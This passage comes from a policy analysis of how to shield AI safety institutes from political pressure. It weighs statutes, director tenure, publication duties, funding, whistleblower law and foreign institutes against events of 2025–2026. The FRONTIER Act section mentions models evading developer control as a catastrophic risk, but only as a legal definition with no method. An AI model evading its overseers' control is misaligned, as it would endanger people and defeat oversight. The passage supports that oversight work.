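In the example so far, the institute never raises a false alarm, so any declaration of danger proves that the danger is real. Real testers make mistakes, so how much a declaration proves also depends on which finding the government wanted.

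Out of 1,000 situations like the one in the example, the danger is real in 100 and absent in 900. The candid institute declares 76 of the real dangers. If it also mistakenly declares a danger in 5% of the safe situations, or 45 of them, then 76 of its 121 declarations are correct. A declaration therefore raises the estimated probability that the danger is real from 10% to 63%.

Pressure to stay silent reduces both correct and mistaken declarations of danger, but it probably blocks a larger share of the mistaken ones. A director who expects to be dismissed will want overwhelming evidence before speaking, and hostile officials can pick apart a weak finding more easily than a strong one. The declarations that get through are therefore probably more reliable than before, though they would not be if pressure blocked both kinds in equal proportion. Suppose the institute under pressure still declares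 24 real dangers but makes only 4 mistaken declarations. Its declarations are then right 24 times out of 28, or 86% of the time.

The intelligence council's work on Venezuela is an example. After Kent asked for a rethink, the analysts had a strong incentive to find a link between the government and the gang if the evidence allowed one. They reached much the same conclusion against their own interest, which makes their second assessment more convincing than their first.

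A government that wants a warning can make its institute's declarations less reliable by encouraging it to report every doubtful sign. Mistaken declarations might rise from 45 to 180 while correct ones stay at 76, so that only 30% of declarations would be right.

The UK directors' letter of November 2026 suited Prime Minister Burnham's plans, and Byrne notes that a parliamentary report a fortnight earlier had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. The letter's credibility therefore depends mostly on its evidence, such as the measurements of cyber ability, and Burnham's decision to publish it adds little. The same warning from the American center would be harder to dismiss, because its officials would have had to defend it to a White House committed to American dominance in AI.

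## Which legal protections would have held

Reformers have suggested six main ways to protect institutes like these. The table tests each against the events of 2025 and 2026, as if it had been law since the start of 2025.

| Protection | What it would probably have stopped or exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in statute | A minister dropping bias by making a speech | The American focus on Chinese models |
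| Fixed term for the director | A dismissal over a finding, if courts upheld the term | The replacement of Collin Burns before he had started |
| Duty to publish or report | The halt on American model reviews | A decision never to run a test |
| Multi-year funding | Some of the squeeze on the American center | Limits on access to models |
| Protection for staff | Reprisals against people who disclose a suppressed finding | Findings nobody looked for |
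| Institutes in other countries | Complete public silence about a released model | The White House's request to delay British testing |

### A mandate in statute

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has been trying to put the American institute into law since 2024. *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025) reported that he would try again after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. At a later hearing, covered by MeriTalk, Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should give CAISI a legal basis.

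Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the American body's fourth name, though the bill's table of contents still uses "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

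Under the bill, the director would make voluntary testing agreements with developers, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center would have to assess American models and those of foreign adversaries, and look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data leaks. The text does not mention loss of control or bias, but the committee added work on standards for AI agents, interpretability and trends in autonomous AI research, which is close to what UK AISI's directors warned Burnham about in November. The director could also examine any other AI system they thought relevant.

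If this bill had been law in 2025, it would have barred Lutnick from abolishing the center or ending its work on American models, neither of which he did. It would have done little to prevent the changes he made. Its broad phrase "national security risks and economic security risks" would have let him prioritize "demonstrable" risks. It would not have stopped him from asking the center to oppose foreign regulation, and it includes supporting American leadership in AI among the center's activities.

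Even a law setting the US institute's name might not have stopped the Trump administration from using another one. Congress named the Department of Defense in law, and the administration calls it the Department of War.

Research on other agencies gives some support to the case for statute. The political scientist David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997, often after a change in political control. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies and found that those Congress created had more protections against presidential control than those that presidents and officials set up on their own authority. Lewis found in a 2004 article that agencies with such protections lasted longer.

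Wide support may explain part of this pattern, because Congress is more likely to protect an agency that already has it. Lewis also measured survival. The American center has survived two renamings, but an agency can survive for decades without publishing anything its government dislikes.

Under H.R. 9363, the center's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law, so the bill would not guarantee its long-term survival. A competing Senate bill would add outside scrutiny. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists reports and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and by an inspector general.

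A statute would protect an institute's mandate better in the United States than in Britain. To change a statutory mandate, an American president needs both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A British government with a large majority, as Kyle's had, can normally pass the bills it wants. If Parliament had required the institute to study bias in 2023, Kyle would have needed a bill to remove that duty. He could probably have passed it, but only after months of debate in which he would have had to explain the change.

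### Who could dismiss the director

A fixed term protects a director only if nobody can end it early. Trump dismissed the labour statistics commissioner in 2025, although commissioners normally serve four years. Congress has often tried to prevent such dismissals by allowing removal only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it.

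The ruling may not cover a testing institute. The Court's examples of executive power were issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court, and the center does none of these. H.R. 9363 would deny its director any regulatory or enforcement authority. The director would probably count as an "inferior officer", someone who works under a more senior official. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal, and two older rulings allow it for some.

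The Congressional Research Service points out that those rulings now look less secure. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, but it did so because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an institute founded in 2023 does not have.

The director has the best chance of keeping legal protection against dismissal if Congress gives them no power over companies. If the institute could halt AI training by issuing a declaration, as in Barten's proposed treaty, it would look much more like the FTC, and a president could probably remove the director before the declaration was issued.

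Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The bill sets no term for the director and no limits on dismissal. It requires an appointment within three months of becoming law but sets no deadline for filling later vacancies, such as the one Chris Fall left in July 2026.

A fixed term would not have kept Fall, who resigned, and the department replaced Burns before he had finished joining. Senate confirmation, which the Congressional Research Service lists among Congress's remaining options, might have helped more in Burns's case, because the White House would have had to withdraw a public nomination and senators could have asked why. But confirmation often takes months, and the center has already struggled to keep its top post filled.

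### A duty to publish or report

A legal duty to publish would have affected the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing model reviews more directly than any other event. But under H.R. 9363, publication would be optional, because the director "may" release an evaluation where they consider it appropriate. Although that would give the decision to the director and not to the White House, a director whom the secretary can dismiss would find it hard to refuse a request not to publish.

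The bill's confidentiality clause could make matters worse. Without a company's consent, the center could not publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether the clause would cover the center's own test results on a model that a company had lent it, but a developer facing a bad result would have a strong incentive to argue that it did.

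Congress would get a yearly report that must cover dangerous abilities that AI systems have now or that the director expects them to "plausibly possess in the upcoming years". This improves on "demonstrable risk" because it requires a forecast. However, the commerce secretary, not the director, would submit the report, and it would be due within 90 days of the president's budget. A finding made just after one report could wait almost a year for the next. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office at any time, but the bill gives the director no similar right to write to Congress.

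A better rule would require the director to send any finding of serious danger to named committees within days, and to publish a short version without technical details. Withholding the American reviews from Congress in June would then have been illegal. The list of required tests matters as much as the deadline, because officials can't report a danger that nobody has tested for.

### The FRONTIER Act

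Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a second bill that comes closer to a duty to declare danger, but the duty would fall on private firms, not the government's institute.

They began in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have put CAISI into law and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had it certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would give the licensing job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how a warning would reach the government:

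1. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier. The verifier can see its unredacted records at any time.
2. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
3. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, renewable on fresh findings.
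4. Congress receives every order, and a report twice a year on how the secretary has used the power.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whatever the damage.

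Under the bill, the verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix. Neither government institute faces any penalty for missing a danger.

But the decision would still rest with one member of the president's cabinet, the commerce secretary, who could receive a referral and do nothing. The summary provides for Congress to see orders, but not referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general, whom a president cannot dismiss, may offer a way round this, because the bill text would let them opt in to receive some reports and referrals. But the bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting, which would limit another source of findings outside federal control.

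Another weakness is the standard for an acceptable model, which would require a verifier to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Scientists can measure some of the risk, but how much danger to accept for a given benefit is a political question. The developer would also choose and pay the verifier, subject to conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO review of verifiers' independence.

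Neither bill was close to becoming law by the autumn. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

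### Money from Congress or from industry

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, double its present budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in the June draft, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on expert staff. The bill would let the center hire 15 specialists at salaries above the normal government scale, which is useful, but 15 is a small number for work with five large developers.

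In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Companies would pay into it voluntarily. They argue that *Slaughter* and other rulings will erode the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should have the government oversee private testers instead of relying on federal ones.

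The proposal to assign auditors, published on 28 September, is a policy memo, not a bill. Assigning auditors would correct a fault in the FRONTIER Act, because an auditor that reported bad news could not lose the work to a more lenient rival. It would also have weakened the effect of the American publication halt if the auditors could publish for themselves. But a developer with something to hide could refuse to pay, and a president who controlled the clearinghouse could use accreditation to apply pressure.

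### Protection for staff who speak out

US law already forbids reprisals against federal employees who reveal a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A suppressed finding about loss of control would fit that description. The law does not protect public disclosure of classified information or of anything that a statute specifically prohibits releasing.

H.R. 9363 could weaken whistleblower protection. Its confidentiality clause is a statutory ban on releasing company information without consent, so an employee who gave such information to a newspaper might no longer be protected. Employees could still go to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals. Trump dismissed the head of that office in February 2025.

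DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the measures in the June draft. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention any. British law protects civil servants who disclose wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

Stronger protection would not have ended the American halt, but it might have let the people who described the halt give their names, which would have made them harder for officials to ignore.

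### Britain's promise and its budget office

In November 2024 Kyle promised to legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary agreements with the institute binding. He also promised to make the institute an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Three months later he changed its priorities in a speech, and in July 2026 Burnham could still move it between departments without a vote.

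On 12 October 2026 the UK government promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including systems that evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also promised to study how organisations should report near misses and how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. This work could produce more evidence about loss of control, but none of the main measures announced would give UK AISI a legal basis.

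In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) promised the same day to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the task to creating the factory inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors, and argued that laws achieve little without expert institutions to apply them. But Parliament created that inspectorate by statute and gave its inspectors the power to enter mills, whereas UK AISI has far more experts but no right to enter any premises.

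The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a closer model. It forecasts the economy and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own financial targets, so ministers often have reason to dislike its findings. The government set it up in 2010, and Parliament established it in law the following year. The law requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year. It also gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does its work and a right to the government information it needs. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, cannot appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a Commons committee.

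These rules have worked fairly well. In March 2025 the OBR cut its growth forecast for that year from 2% to 1%, and the chancellor had to present her plans alongside the lower forecast.

The system failed once, in September 2022, when Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had offered to prepare one, but he could legally go ahead without it because the law required two forecasts a year, not one for every major announcement. The markets reacted badly, and in 2024 Parliament required an OBR assessment of any sufficiently large tax or spending measure, whether or not the chancellor asks for one.

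A similar law for UK AISI would tie its reports to events that ministers do not control, such as the release of a new frontier model or a serious incident. It would have put the institute's absence from the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public record immediately, but it would not have given the institute access to the model. The OBR has a right to information because the government holds it, whereas UK AISI needs information from foreign companies, so Parliament would also have to impose duties on developers.

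### Other countries' institutes

People can learn much more from an institute's silence when there is a second institute, but only if the two do not face the same pressure. The existing international network is a weak safeguard by this standard.

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the third name to lose the word "safety" in a year. The members probably chose wording that all of them could accept after the British and American changes. They were not collectively retreating from the subject, since several of them, including Japan, Singapore and South Korea, kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

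The network's new name describes methods, though many of its institutes still test for danger. If members had to find a neutral name to keep everyone in the network, they would find it far harder to agree on a joint declaration that an American model was about to escape control. The network is therefore better suited to sharing tests than to issuing warnings. An individual institute can still speak on its own, as UK AISI did when it published its cyber tests of two American models while the American center was silent.

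H.R. 9363 would let the director of the American institute share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, but would not require it, so the White House could still have made its September 2026 request. The bill would not allow these exchanges with institutes in adversary countries such as China, whose participation Barten's treaty would need.

The European Union has a stronger position than the network's other members because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. A developer that wants to sell in Europe cannot simply decline. This power is less useful for a model that a company keeps for its own research, where some of the risk of losing control may first appear.

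### What independence would cost

An independent institute might have less access to secret information. UK AISI works with intelligence and defence bodies, and some of its tests use knowledge about weapons that those bodies would hesitate to give to an outside organisation. Parliament could grant a right of access, as it did for the OBR, but details of how to build a pathogen are more dangerous to share than Treasury spreadsheets. Companies would also want assurances, such as the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363, which could let them keep some findings from the public.

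The institute could also lose the influence that comes from working for the prime minister. The Office for Budget Responsibility's independence comes with a narrow remit, since the law forbids it to assess alternatives to government policy. An AI institute under the same rule could report that loss of control was near, but not whether a pause in training would help.

Accountability is harder, because officials whom no minister can remove must still answer for their mistakes, even if elected politicians decide how to respond to their findings. A legislature can hold them to account. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after his office accidentally made its Budget forecasts available online before the chancellor's speech. He informed both the chancellor and the Commons committee that had approved his appointment.
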